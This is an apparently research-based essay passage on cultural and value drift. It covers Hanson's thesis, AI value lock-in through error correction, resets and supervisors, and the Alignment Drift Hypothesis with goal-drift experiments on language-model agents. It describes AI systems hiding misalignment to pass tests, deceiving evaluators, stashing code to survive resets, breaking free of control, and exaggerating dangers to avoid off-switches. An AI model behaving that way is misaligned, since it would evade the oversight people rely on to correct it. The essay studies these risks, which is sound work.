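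This forecast is the weakest part of the argument. Hanson says the Amish number about 400,000 and double every 20 years. At that rate they would reach about 400 million in two centuries and match today's world population in nearly 290 years. Vallinder cites an assessment that growth may already be slowing in some such groups. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan adds that the economist Charles Jones, whose model links innovation to population, says his results are not a forecast. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI would keep innovation going, and AI has advanced so quickly that a long halt in innovation now looks unlikely.

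Birth rates could still be evidence of drift even if the forecast is wrong. The main rival explanation is that people are responding to incentives. Hannusch and Yum (2026) describe theories in which rising wages for women increased the income a family gives up by raising children. A writer for the Cato Institute applies this reasoning to immigrants in the United States. He thinks they are adjusting to the high value of their time there rather than to a low-fertility culture.

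Incentives explain some of the evidence well. According to *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025), countries with more education, higher incomes or lower mortality tend to have fewer births, as the classic economic theories predict. But over the past 60 years, the countries that improved most on these measures did not have much larger declines in fertility. The paper argues that marriage and inheritance customs, along with the spread of norms, help explain why. In *Gender Egalitarianism, Fertility, and an Attribution Error*, Gietel-Basten concedes that Nordic fertility has fallen in ways that a theory based on gender equality may not have predicted. Norms and incentives also interact, because the cost of raising a child depends on parents' wages and on norms about how many hours of their time a child needs.

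So norms probably matter, but a change in norms need not be drift. Vallinder uses "cultural drift" in the standard sense, for the cultural counterpart of genetic drift, while Hanson uses it for any change that selection among cultures does not keep in check. Hanson told Ivan that youth movements have their own aims, but that these aims have little to do with what would help a society last. He called the result "kind of random" from the point of view of adaptation.

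If independent cultures change randomly and without bias, they should spread apart, as the mutation accumulation lines did, while their average stays the same. Hanson was puzzled that so many trends pushed fertility in the same direction. But if he is right that the world's elites share one culture, countries are not independent lines, and a single line can drift far in one direction by chance.

Selection within cultures would explain the shared direction more directly. Vallinder describes prestige bias, the tendency to copy people with high status. If long education and demanding careers bring status but leave less time for children, norms that lower fertility will spread because people find them attractive. Selection would then be strong but favour something other than the number of descendants. Hanson's thesis could still hold in a weaker form, in which competition between cultures used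 to remove such norms but no longer does.

### Can reasoning replace selection?

If a society notices a harmful norm, it might correct the norm rather than die out. In what Vallinder calls guided variation, people use experience or reasoning to change what they have learned before they pass it on, which did not happen in any of the biological cases.

Reasoning can fail when the effects of a practice are slow or hidden. Vallinder retells how explorers ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1860. A local Aboriginal group gave them bread made from the nardoo plant, and they learned to find the plant and bake the bread themselves. But they didn't know the elaborate procedure, developed through generations of trial and error, that makes nardoo safe and digestible. They grew weaker as they ate it, and some starved.

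Hanson's doubts are mostly about motivation. He says people seldom choose norms by asking what would help their society last, and that the bad reputation of social Darwinism has made the question taboo. China's government knows its birth rate is low and has unusual power to act, yet he sees no measures on the scale the problem requires. Hanson also says that arguments rarely change values, in a debate that Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. A shared norm may also prevent the experiments that would expose a mistake. For example, Vallinder mentions that in early 2020 no country allowed researchers to test COVID-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers.

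Yet Hanson's remedies rely on deliberate correction. He suggests letting profit-seeking firms run more of life, or adopting futarchy, a system of government that would use betting markets to find the policies most likely to achieve an agreed goal. In October 2026, he was still looking for ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". He therefore holds that reasoning needs feedback and incentives, which is more plausible than the claim that only selection can correct errors.

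Deliberate correction should be easier for AI than for a society, which has no stored copy of its norms to restore. A developer can return to an archived model, but one without rivals might have little reason to do so.

### The forecast for digital minds

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson applies the same conditions to AI systems and to brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains. He assumes both would take their main norms from a culture, as people do. Their economy might double every few months, so he asks how strong selection and drift would be relative to that pace.

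Hanson expects selection to rise sharply if regulation allows it. Digital minds could multiply faster than the economy grew, so their wages would soon fall to subsistence level, and poverty, disease and war could again eliminate those that did badly. Cultural variety could fall, because cheap communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, or rise, because different groups might handle the transition from humans to machines differently. Hanson sees no reason for the natural rate of drift to differ much from the human rate if digital minds inherit both our reluctance to change and our admiration for activists.

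Hanson told Ivan that AI would plausibly fix only one of the four conditions, which might not be enough. Low wages would make individual AI systems compete, but that competition cannot select for or against a norm they all share. If a million AI workers descended from one model, faster workers might displace slower ones while all kept the same attitude to honesty. Competition could change that attitude only if some workers came to differ in it.

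Hanson is somewhat more optimistic in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, because people who don't want markets to control human life seem more willing to let markets control AI. He draws a similar contrast among humans in *AI is Acceleration*. He thinks competition has kept work norms adaptive, while wealthy societies have shielded love, friendship, parenting and government from it, and norms in those areas have drifted.

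Strict human control could block this solution. Hanson expects that hostility and fear of misalignment (AI having goals that people did not intend) may lead humans to prevent AI systems from forming their own cultures. AI values would then follow human values, and both would keep drifting until the AI systems broke free, which might go badly for humans. He calls this prolonged drift a "neglected cost of AI safety efforts".

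This drawback is real only if human culture is drifting into serious trouble and free competition among AI systems would help. It is doubtful that competition would help humans, because AI cultures could thrive without benefiting people. Control could also hold AI to a fixed standard rather than to whatever humans currently believe, and some researchers think AI could keep its values stable for a very long time.

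But Hanson is right that a standard can also drift. If a developer's staff judged each new model by their own current opinions, the models and the staff could change together unnoticed, unless someone also compared the new models with an archived one.

Hanson's forecast of strong selection also depends on competition continuing. If one institution kept a few lines of models and had no rivals, variety and selection would both be low, and by his reasoning AI values should drift as human norms have. He estimates the drift rate by comparing AIs with people, so experiments on AI models are better evidence of how fast their values change.

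### Adaptive is not the same as good

In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critic asks from whose perspective drift is a problem. The critic argues that if the Amish replaced a liberal culture that had too few children, selection would be working as it should. Hanson replies that people value things about their culture that its replacement would destroy, and that looking at the culture from outside helps them see the threat. He adds that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent Christian culture from replacing it.

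On this view, adaptiveness is mainly a way to preserve other things people value. In his own culture, Hanson most values open intellectual inquiry, and he advises people to combine whatever they cherish with something adaptive. Ivan suspects that this reasoning is circular, because the wish to protect cherished values from selection may be what made the culture maladaptive.

In the biological cases, decay usually means a loss of fitness, but a value can lose fitness without becoming worse. Open inquiry would lose fitness, for example, if dogmatic groups had more children. Competition can also favour practices that most people reject. Hanson suggests that for-profit orphanages would raise many more children if they could sell them at 18. He admits that most people hate such ideas but thinks they belong on the list of possible solutions. Boudry and Friederich describe Hendrycks's fear that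 natural selection would give AIs drives for dominance and self-preservation. Few people would regret it if those drives weakened after competition ended.

Philosophers disagree about whether a value's success under selection is a reason to trust it. Vallinder argues that long trial and error can produce better institutions than anyone could design, so societies should be wary of fixing their values permanently. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss the opposite argument, that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that undermines them. Loyalty to one's own group, for example, might have spread because loyal groups won wars, whether or not it was right. The survival of the nardoo procedure, by contrast, is good evidence that it does what people want from it.

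Anyone who predicts that AI values will degrade therefore needs to state the standard they are judging those values by. Suppose competition had rewarded models for flattering users, and the flattery faded after competition ended. The models would be less fit if competition returned, and they would differ from their archived ancestor, but most people would still call the change an improvement.

Distance from an archived model is the easiest of these standards to apply, but it penalizes correcting the ancestor's faults. Vallinder notes that people today find some values of almost every earlier era defective or horrifying, and expects future generations to feel the same about ours. Human judges could allow for such improvements, but their own values also change.

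Another possible standard is what people would approve of after careful reflection. In the debate that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson's opponent, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse modern values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson answers that they might still deplore other changes, such as the loss of their gods and of respect for elders and family lines. Researchers can measure how far a model has moved from its ancestor without settling this dispute, but they need to choose a standard before they can call the change a loss.

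## An AI institution that stores its values with error correction

Hanson expects AI norms to drift about as fast as human ones. By contrast, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let an institution keep its values unchanged for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

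Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to store detailed values without losing information, to build AI systems that keep pursuing those values, and to defend the resulting institution against everyone else. They consider the case for storage and defence solid. Because they cannot rule out every source of change, they are less sure that the systems would keep pursuing the stored values. They argue only that such an institution is feasible, and leave open whether anyone is likely to build one or should.

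### Copies that vote

Digital error correction means storing information with enough redundancy that a computer can detect and repair damage. The simplest method keeps several copies of each bit and goes with the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two copies are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

With five copies, at least three have to fail for the majority to be wrong, and the chance of that falls to about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies cuts it roughly thirtyfold. If the computer regularly resets every copy to the majority version, damage doesn't build up from one check to the next.

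Codes that spread the protection across a long message take less space than keeping whole copies. The noisy-channel theorem, a result from information theory, implies that such codes can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes while lengthening the message only by a constant factor.

An institution also has to compute with its data, and errors can accumulate over a long computation. It can reduce them by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. To keep the same overall reliability over w steps, the chance of failure per step must shrink in proportion to 1/w. That chance falls exponentially as machines are added, so the number of machines only has to grow in proportion to log w, and the total number of operations in proportion to w log w. With a 1% error rate per machine, 11 machines per step keep the chance of any failure in a million steps below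 1%, and a trillion steps require only 19. The machinery that counts the votes can fail too, but a suitable design keeps such failures rare.

These methods work only if the stored values are discrete. A bit is either 0 or 1, so a computer can restore a slightly weakened signal exactly. If a system stored a value as a continuous voltage, nothing would distinguish the original voltage from a slightly shifted one. DNA is also discrete, and cells repair it, though Lenski's mutators show that the repair can break down.

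Errors also have to be largely independent. If one event in a thousand flips every copy at once, adding copies cannot push the error rate below 0.1%. Institutions can reduce this risk by keeping copies far apart. If an institution keeps copies at five sites, each with an independent 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy, and replaces any lost copy within a day, the chance of losing all five on the same day at some point in a billion years is about 0.04%. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack would be likely to destroy the information.

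### Changes that are not copying errors

Written rules are a poor way to store values, because nobody can ask their authors about new cases. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the Bible doesn't record enough of its authors' views to show what they would have thought about new technologies. They suggest storing whole minds instead, such as brain emulations or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders.

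A stored mind is useful only if it can learn about the case it is handling, and learning might change its values. Engineers may find a way to keep an AI system's goals in a separate component that learning doesn't change. But humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If AGI is similar, new experiences could occasionally shift its values even if every computer worked perfectly. Error correction would then preserve the new values.

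Voting can remove some of these learned changes, but only if they are mostly random. If experiences tend to push the copies in the same direction, voting can make decay more certain. Suppose 101 copies of a system consider the same question after separate experiences, and each has a 40% chance of reaching a judgement that the original would have rejected. The majority will reach that judgement only about 2% of the time. If each copy's chance is 60%, the majority will reach it about 98% of the time.

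### Resets, supervisors and archived minds

Finnveden and colleagues would limit the power of any system that has learned a great deal since its last thorough check. For a new or important question, the institution would start up an archived mind with the original values and tell it only what it needed to know. To stop the briefing from deciding the answer, it would brief several copies in different ways and let some of them advise on how to brief the others. All the copies would then discuss the case.

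Other systems would do the everyday work, trying to act as the archived minds would recommend. If a job required little memory, the institution could often reset the system to a tested state. Scientific research needs a longer memory, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would supervise the researchers and approve each new design. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could block a catastrophic one.

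The institution would also keep testing its systems, for example in simulated emergencies or with tools that read a model's internal reasoning. If many systems needed to learn an important fact, a few copies could learn it and take the tests before the rest learned it. Thorough tests would use a lot of resources, so the institution could start with simpler ones and test more thoroughly when something looked wrong.

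In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill restates the plan and compares it to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Lenski's frozen bacteria let researchers measure how far their descendants had changed, but MacAskill's archived founders would also have the authority to overrule their successors.

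Most systems could try to do what the archived judges wanted without fully understanding the founders' values. Supervisors would check whether a system had accurate beliefs about the judges' opinions and acted on them, which is easier than checking its grasp of a complex moral code. Relying on the judges makes them a single point of failure, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several and settling disagreements between them before anyone applies a ruling widely.

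### Telling drift from learning

An AI system must sometimes change its judgements to apply old values to new facts, so the institution has to distinguish drift from proper learning. Finnveden and colleagues describe three signs of drift. The examples below use a hypothetical system that has protected free elections for fifty years.

- **Plain contradiction.** The system proposes to abolish elections. The founders stated their values so clearly that any sensible listener would see the conflict.
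- **Rejection by a less-informed copy.** The system proposes to replace ballots with software that infers people's votes from their private messages. The founders never considered such software. But an archived copy hears a short, faithful summary of the plan and is confident that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- **Dependence on irrelevant details.** Someone asks whether digital minds should vote. Copies that hear the arguments in favour first say yes, and copies that hear the arguments against first say no. The copies themselves agree that the order should not matter.

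The first sign will catch only crude changes. The second can give false alarms, because a summary that leaves anything out can make a good decision sound terrible. Finnveden and colleagues' proposal would therefore need either a strict definition of a faithful summary or archived copies that are very reluctant to condemn a decision. Even then, if the founders had firmly believed that only men should vote, their archived copy would have classed letting women vote as drift.

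The third sign shows that a judgement is unreliable, but a judgement without it may still be wrong. If all the copies share a flaw in their reasoning, a bad argument that exploits the flaw may persuade them regardless of the order in which they hear the arguments.

### Preserving a way of deciding

An institution could avoid making its founders' blind spots permanent by preserving a procedure for changing its values. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. MacAskill counts values that include a procedure for their own revision among those that could persist. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns, as Vallinder does, against fixing values permanently, because human values are incomplete at any moment. *Liberalism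 Forever* (2026) favours adapting existing liberal institutions to manage the far future over inventing radically new ones.

A constitution could let citizens change any law by majority vote and have AI systems enforce the result. The laws could change completely over the centuries, but the AI systems would still need fixed rules about who may vote, how to count the votes and how citizens can amend the voting rules. Otherwise a majority could take the vote away from its opponents and end the procedure. The definition of a citizen would matter even more once minds were easy to copy, because someone could win every election by making enough copies of a supporter.

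The procedure would also have to protect how voters form their opinions. MacAskill expects future societies to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of their own children. A government that designed its voters could hold honest elections forever without risk of losing. To prevent this, the constitution would need a lasting distinction between persuasion and manipulation, and drawing that distinction is itself a moral judgement.

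These commitments can also conflict. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that wants to stay in power, obey a human population and avoid interfering with that population's beliefs. If a new technology led people to want a different system, the institution would have to give up one of the three. A procedure that is open to revision must sometimes allow people to replace the institution that protects it.

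Preserving a procedure therefore requires fewer moral choices than preserving a complete set of values, but someone still has to make those choices, and error correction would preserve any mistakes they make. Finnveden and colleagues consider it possible that careful reflection would eventually lead everyone to similar conclusions. If so, the choice of starting values would matter less, and only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different values for long.

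### What the plan depends on

All these safeguards assume that the institution can build AI systems that share its goals. If the archived mind had a hidden fault, every reset would restore that fault. Finnveden and colleagues admit that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling humans, though they expect that enough time and effort would solve the problem.

One such fault could come from the way developers instil values. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI capable of responding to reasons would treat rules imposed under threat of retraining as external constraints rather than its own values. An institution might then archive a mind that obeyed only because of the threat, and archiving it would not reveal this. The worry is weaker for a system that already wants what its founders want, since it would have its own reason to welcome checks against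 drift.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a broader objection by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of superhuman AI to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, and a failure could leave no second chance. Majority voting partly answers this objection because it builds a reliable system from unreliable parts. But copies of one program share its bugs, so they can all fail together. Separately designed systems would share fewer bugs, though they might interpret the founders' values differently.

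Yampolskiy adds that a system able to modify itself could store pieces of its code elsewhere, where a reset would not remove them. Even ordinary work records could carry a drifted system's opinions to its reset successors, so the institution would have to inspect its files as well as its models.

The plan also requires protection from outsiders. Foreign powers, rebellions, new technologies and the deaths of leaders have all changed past regimes. AI systems need not age, and they could replace the soldiers and officials whose disloyalty has brought governments down. To handle the remaining threats, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival of similar strength or settling space beyond its control. They think it would have enough resources for a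 loyal AI to watch every person, though they doubt this would be necessary.

Such an institution may never exist. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists several possible outcomes after someone builds AGI, including one where competitors soon catch up. MacAskill thinks values could still persist without a world government. A single country could lock in its own constitution, or two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them. A government secure for ten years could also use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

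### The price of staying the same

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could stop all technological and social change. A less drastic institution could ban only the kinds of philosophy that might unsettle its values. It could also use simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them away from its other AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would want to do this.

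Their strongest evidence for stability therefore concerns a society that has given up inquiry. An institution that kept a procedure for moral reflection would have to let in arguments whose effects it could not foresee, and bad ones might get through. It could repeat its deliberations under varied conditions and review them more carefully, but it could not keep reflection open and still be nearly certain of stability, as a stagnant society could.

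Resets may also wrong the AI systems themselves. Finnveden and colleagues say that some of their methods would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too. They add that very different minds might not suffer from the same treatment, and that designers might be able to build systems for which resets are harmless. An institution would need to establish that its resets do no harm before relying on millions of them. An unscrupulous institution might skip this step, so the moral objection does not make the plan less feasible.

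Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts that digital systems could preserve values almost perfectly and sees this as the danger. It considers ways to keep a bad regime from becoming permanent, such as adding random noise to an AI ruler's weights, forcing it to restart regularly or designing it to wear out. Adding noise would be deliberate mutation, and Formation Research concedes it would probably make the system less capable in general. There is also no reason to expect random changes to improve the system's values. A forced restart seems more useful, because it would interrupt the ruler's control and give others a chance to act, even if the ruler came back with the same aims.

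### Who checks the checkers

Supervisors and testers can drift too. A tester may have to read an argument to find out whether it has corrupted a system, and the argument could then corrupt the tester. Finnveden and colleagues reply that only a few testers need to notice the problem without being affected. Those testers could raise the alarm, and the institution would reset both the system and its testers.

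It is difficult to choose how many testers must raise an alarm to trigger a reset. If each of 1,000 testers independently raises a false alarm in 0.1% of tests, at least one will do so in 63% of tests. Requiring ten alarms would reduce needless resets to about one in ten million tests, but a real change that only nine testers noticed would not trigger a reset. The evidence in the next section on how well people can detect altered values in AI models is relevant to setting this threshold.

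The chain of checkers ends with the archived mind, which cannot have drifted while nobody was running it. But all its information about the present comes from newer systems. If those systems have drifted, they may describe a harmful plan in terms that the archived mind would approve. Giving different briefings to different copies helps only if at least one briefing includes the facts that matter. The archived mind also cannot start itself, so some current system or person has to load it, ask the right question and follow the answer.

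### Whether competition would keep shaping values

Even a well-designed institution might not last if rivals gained an advantage by doing without its safeguards. Some researchers expect an AI system's ultimate goals to stop affecting how well it competes. A system that cared only about poetry could run factories as efficiently as its rivals, gather resources and use them for poetry later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might even stabilise without much deliberate effort if all goals were equally competitive, people were immortal, technology had stopped advancing and developers could easily give AI any goal.

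However, the poetry-loving system has to check that its successors will still care about poetry. A rival that would accept any powerful successor could skip those checks and experiment more freely. Suppose checking reduces an institution's growth from 10% to 9% a year. A rival that started at the same size would be about 2.5 times as large after a century and nearly 100 times as large after five centuries. Because preserving values would slow growth, they would remain under selection, much as eyes may be in cavefish.

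Finnveden and colleagues warn that drift could also make an institution a weaker competitor, because parts with slightly different values might come into conflict. Competition might therefore favour institutions that check for drift, but less than they would need to for full stability.

When MacAskill summarised his argument in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, one reader raised a related objection. The reader compared self-modification and the design of new beings to faster evolution, and predicted that actors who locked in their values would lose to those who could still change. This is a serious objection to a plan for one country among many, but it has less force against an institution that is already dominant. Finnveden and colleagues think new technology would be unlikely to give a powerless group enough of an advantage to overtake such an institution.

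Another reader doubted that a civilisation spread over many star systems could communicate often enough to stay the same. Each settlement could carry its own error-corrected archive, so distance alone would not corrupt the record of the founders' values. But the settlements would face different cases and could not quickly consult a central judge, so their interpretations might diverge.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson gives another reason to doubt that an institution without rivals would stay stable. He notes that some kinds of systems innovate and grow over time while others decay and die, and suggests that global governance may increase the risk of decay. Archived models would preserve an institution's old skills, but those skills, like the norms of Hanson's cultures, might not suit new conditions.

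Competition can continue inside an institution after it becomes dominant. If its leaders gave more computing power to the divisions that reported the best results, AI systems that were good at producing impressive reports would multiply, whatever their values. The archived judges would have to watch for this too, relying partly on information from the winning divisions.

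## The hypothesis that aligned AI systems drift into misalignment

An institution cannot reset an AI system whose values have changed unless it notices the change. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) consider whether any fixed set of tests would be good enough to detect such changes. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an AI system that starts out aligned, meaning that it has the values its developers intended, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. Under the hypothesis, this happens even if developers select for apparent alignment at every step, as long as their measures are fixed and unreliable.

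The post, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. The agent has a long-term memory, and its values shift as memories build up. Developers retrain copies that fail their tests, but these copies later drift again. Copies that change without failing a test stay as they are, so they gradually become more common.

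### Why random change might lead away from alignment

Clymer and colleagues argue for the hypothesis by analogy with thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room loses its heat because heat concentrated in one place is a rare arrangement, and random molecular motion almost always leads to more common ones. They suggest that alignment is similarly specific. If few of the possible settings of a model's weights produce the intended values, random changes should usually lead out of that small set and seldom back into it.

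Suppose a system's values consist of 20 yes-or-no dispositions, and developers want one particular answer for each. Only one of about a million combinations is completely right. If a system starts with that combination and each round of retraining flips one disposition at random, the first flip always makes the system worse. Once ten dispositions are wrong, a flip is as likely to help as to harm, and the number of wrong dispositions then fluctuates around ten.

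The decline in this example occurs because the system starts at an extreme. Mutational bias would produce a similar decline, but here each disposition is as likely to change in one direction as in the other. Separate lines of models would all become less aligned, but they would end up with different sets of wrong dispositions. How bad this is depends on the definition of alignment, since a system with 19 correct dispositions is misaligned only if every disposition matters.

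Mutation accumulation experiments measure the direction of change, but in the argument from specificity it is inferred from the number of possible outcomes. That inference is valid only if errors lead to each outcome about equally often. Retraining pulls a model towards the behaviour in its training data, so a few outcomes may be far more likely than the rest.

### Hidden misalignment is specific too

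Clymer and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. While developers keep testing, a system that drifts into misalignment must still pass the tests. Few configurations are both misaligned and able to pass, just as few are aligned, so random change might lead out of hidden misalignment as easily as out of alignment.

The hypothesis needs some reason why systems would move mainly in one direction. One candidate is the counting argument, which holds that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. A system with almost any goal might try to look aligned so that developers would leave it alone. Clymer and colleagues break the argument into three claims about the space of all possible weights:

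1. The regions of hidden misalignment are, in total, much larger than the regions of alignment.
2. A path connects the two along which the model's training score stays good. Otherwise training would push a drifting model back.
3. After many training steps, a model is more likely to be in a larger region, wherever it started.

They knew of no experiment that had tested these claims. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the argument that AI systems are likely to scheme against their developers because more possible goals lead to scheming than don't. The same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new, because far more functions fit the data than generalise from it, but trained networks often generalise well.

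The second claim is also doubtful. To fool a test, a model might have to distort its internal picture of its situation, and this could make it worse at other work, such as writing code. Training would then select against the distortion. This would be an AI version of buttressing pleiotropy, in which a trait survives because it shares mechanisms with useful traits.

This objection holds only while developers keep testing. If they stopped after competition ended, misaligned systems would no longer have to look aligned, and the simpler argument from specificity would apply again.

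### How removing unstable agents slows drift

Clymer and colleagues built a simple model to estimate how fast drift might happen. It starts with 10,000 aligned agents. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and developers either always or never detect that agent's misalignment. They replace the misaligned agents they detect with aligned ones, which take their drift probability and detectability from values already in the population.

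Alignment fell surprisingly slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Developers soon detect and remove many of the agents that drift quickly, so the remaining agents are mostly slower to drift. After 20 steps, for example, most of them take more than 20 steps to drift.

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the aligned agents at step t have an average chance of about 1/t of drifting, and developers miss a small share k of the agents that drift. The misaligned share of the population after t steps is then roughly

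k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t) ≈ k ln t,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If k is 1%, about 7% of agents are misaligned after a thousand steps and about 14% after a million.

The result depends heavily on the starting population. When Clymer and colleagues began with fewer of the agents that drift very slowly, misalignment built up for longer before drift slowed. In the rough calculation, if every agent had at least a 1% chance of drifting per step, the slowdown would stop after about 100 steps. The population would then lose about 0.01% of its aligned agents per step, and almost none would remain after 100,000 steps.

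The slowdown also requires developers to keep removing agents. If drift probabilities were spread evenly between zero and one and nobody removed any agents, only about 9% of the population would still be aligned after ten steps. In the model, misaligned agents that go undetected never become aligned again, so misalignment can only grow. If retraining sometimes repaired values by accident, the decline would level off, as in Lynch's model of a decaying trait.

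Selection can also favour stability without anyone testing for it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* describes an effect that biologists call "survival of the flattest". A population on a high, narrow fitness peak loses many descendants to mutation, while one on a lower, broader peak loses few. For a trait with two dimensions, the paper's formula gives a long-run growth rate of

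f × 2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)),

where f is the height of the peak and ν is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the peak's width. A peak of height 1 that is only as wide as a typical mutation gives a rate of 0.38. A peak of height 0.6 that is ten times as wide gives 0.54, so its population eventually takes over. By this reasoning, AI values that still work when slightly altered could outlast values that have to be exactly right. But the formula assumes that mutations are equally likely in every direction, which the paper considers unrealistic for AI systems that design their successors.

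### Selection on an imperfect signal

Selecting harder for alignment can prevent drift only up to a point if developers' measure of alignment is unreliable. If they train an AI system until a detector stops reporting problems, the training might improve the system's values, or it might make the detector less accurate for that system. In a second simple model by Clymer and colleagues, each correction did some of both. Alignment eventually fell to zero, although the detector still reported no problems. When fooling the detector also made the system less capable, alignment no longer fell to zero.

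*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* examines the same problem in a population of models. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and a separate effect on the model's score in an alignment test. Deceptive beliefs raise the score but have negative true value. Models with higher scores leave more descendants, and mutation replaces some of their beliefs with random ones.

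Under the strongest selection, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, because it kept supplying beliefs that scored well. True value did not improve. The slight fall in true value under stronger selection, noted earlier, would be decay caused by selection if it were real, but it may be due to chance. In similar simulations without mutation, true value varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.125. If it varied as much here, averages of 50 runs could easily differ by 0.025, the size of the fall. The simulation is better evidence that strong selection can greatly improve test scores without improving values.

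The accuracy of the test mattered much more than the strength of selection. In the simplest version, average true value rose from −0.028 when test results were uncorrelated with true value to 0.398 when they were perfectly correlated. It ranged only from 0.174 to 0.227 when the strength of selection changed. In a more complex version, updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value on its own. Combining such updates with mutation and steadily better detection raised true value by 0.122 and reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 percentage points.

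*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* proves a related result. If deceiving human evaluators helps an AI system reproduce, beyond what its real ability contributes, evolution will favour both ability and deception. The proof assumes that every system has some chance of producing a line of exact copies. Accurate copying would therefore not solve the problem, since it would preserve successful deceivers too. The paper suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. That would remove one reward for deception, but many values people care about are hard to turn into such tasks.

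Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* describes another hypothesis in which selection, rather than random change, makes AI systems worse. Brendan Kelter argues that AI systems will tend to treat humans worse as their influence over the shared environment grows, and calls this "Systematic Alignment Decay". If the selection comes from competition among AI systems, ending competition would remove the cause of this decay but would not stop random drift.

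### A test on two models

Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment to see whether models drift when nothing selects for alignment. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 70B on general instructions and answers that were not meant to make it more or less aligned. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave it dilemmas in which it could protect itself by breaking the law or misleading people. In one, a company asks an AI model for technical advice on a law that would require off-switches for AI. The model can give an honest assessment or exaggerate the dangers to protect its own freedom.

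The Llama model hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis does not predict. Clymer and colleagues could not explain the difference and called the results inconclusive.

The Llama result looks like persistence and the GPT-4o-mini result like wandering, but one line of each model is too few to be sure. Researchers would need to fine-tune many copies of each model separately, on different samples of data, as in a mutation accumulation experiment. The data may also not have been neutral, because GPT-4 wrote the answers. It had already gone through safety training, so fine-tuning on its answers may have reinforced good behaviour.

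Clymer and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that the hypothesis was probably false for the AI agents of the time, though it might fit more powerful ones better. For example, they wrote, if the hypothesis were true, DeepSeek-R1-Zero should have been especially prone to misalignment because it had no training to be honest or harmless, yet its written reasoning seemed mostly benign. They also thought that most known cases of misalignment resembled characters in the training text or behaviour that training had rewarded, not goals that models had acquired at random. But they also cited evidence, examined in the next section, that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training.

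One reader of the post suggested that damage to a model's fine-tuning would mostly return it to the behaviour of the base model, which has learned only to predict text. That behaviour might be incoherent and sometimes bad, but it would not amount to a new set of goals. If the reader is right, where the drift ends depends much more on what the model learned first than on how many goals are possible.

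The hypothesis could become true of future models even if it is false of today's. Clymer and colleagues expect future agents to go through more training and build up longer memories, which could speed up drift. They also expect agents to get better at hiding it. But AI systems could do much of the work of looking for drift, and many people keep roughly the same values for years.

### Agents that lose track of a goal

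Researchers have more closely studied a faster process, in which an agent departs from its assigned goal during one long task. This drift normally ends with the task because the model's weights do not change.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent's standing instructions told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then received news stories and emails favouring the other goal, but none that ordered them to switch. The researchers compared each agent's purchases with those it made without this pressure. For example, if the share of its budget spent on stocks that suited its assigned goal fell from 80% to 60%, its drift score was 0.2.

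When the goal was stated simply, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those with the emissions goal. More emphatic instructions greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, agents with emphatic instructions had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to the emissions goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of words), although it occasionally failed to sell those it already held.

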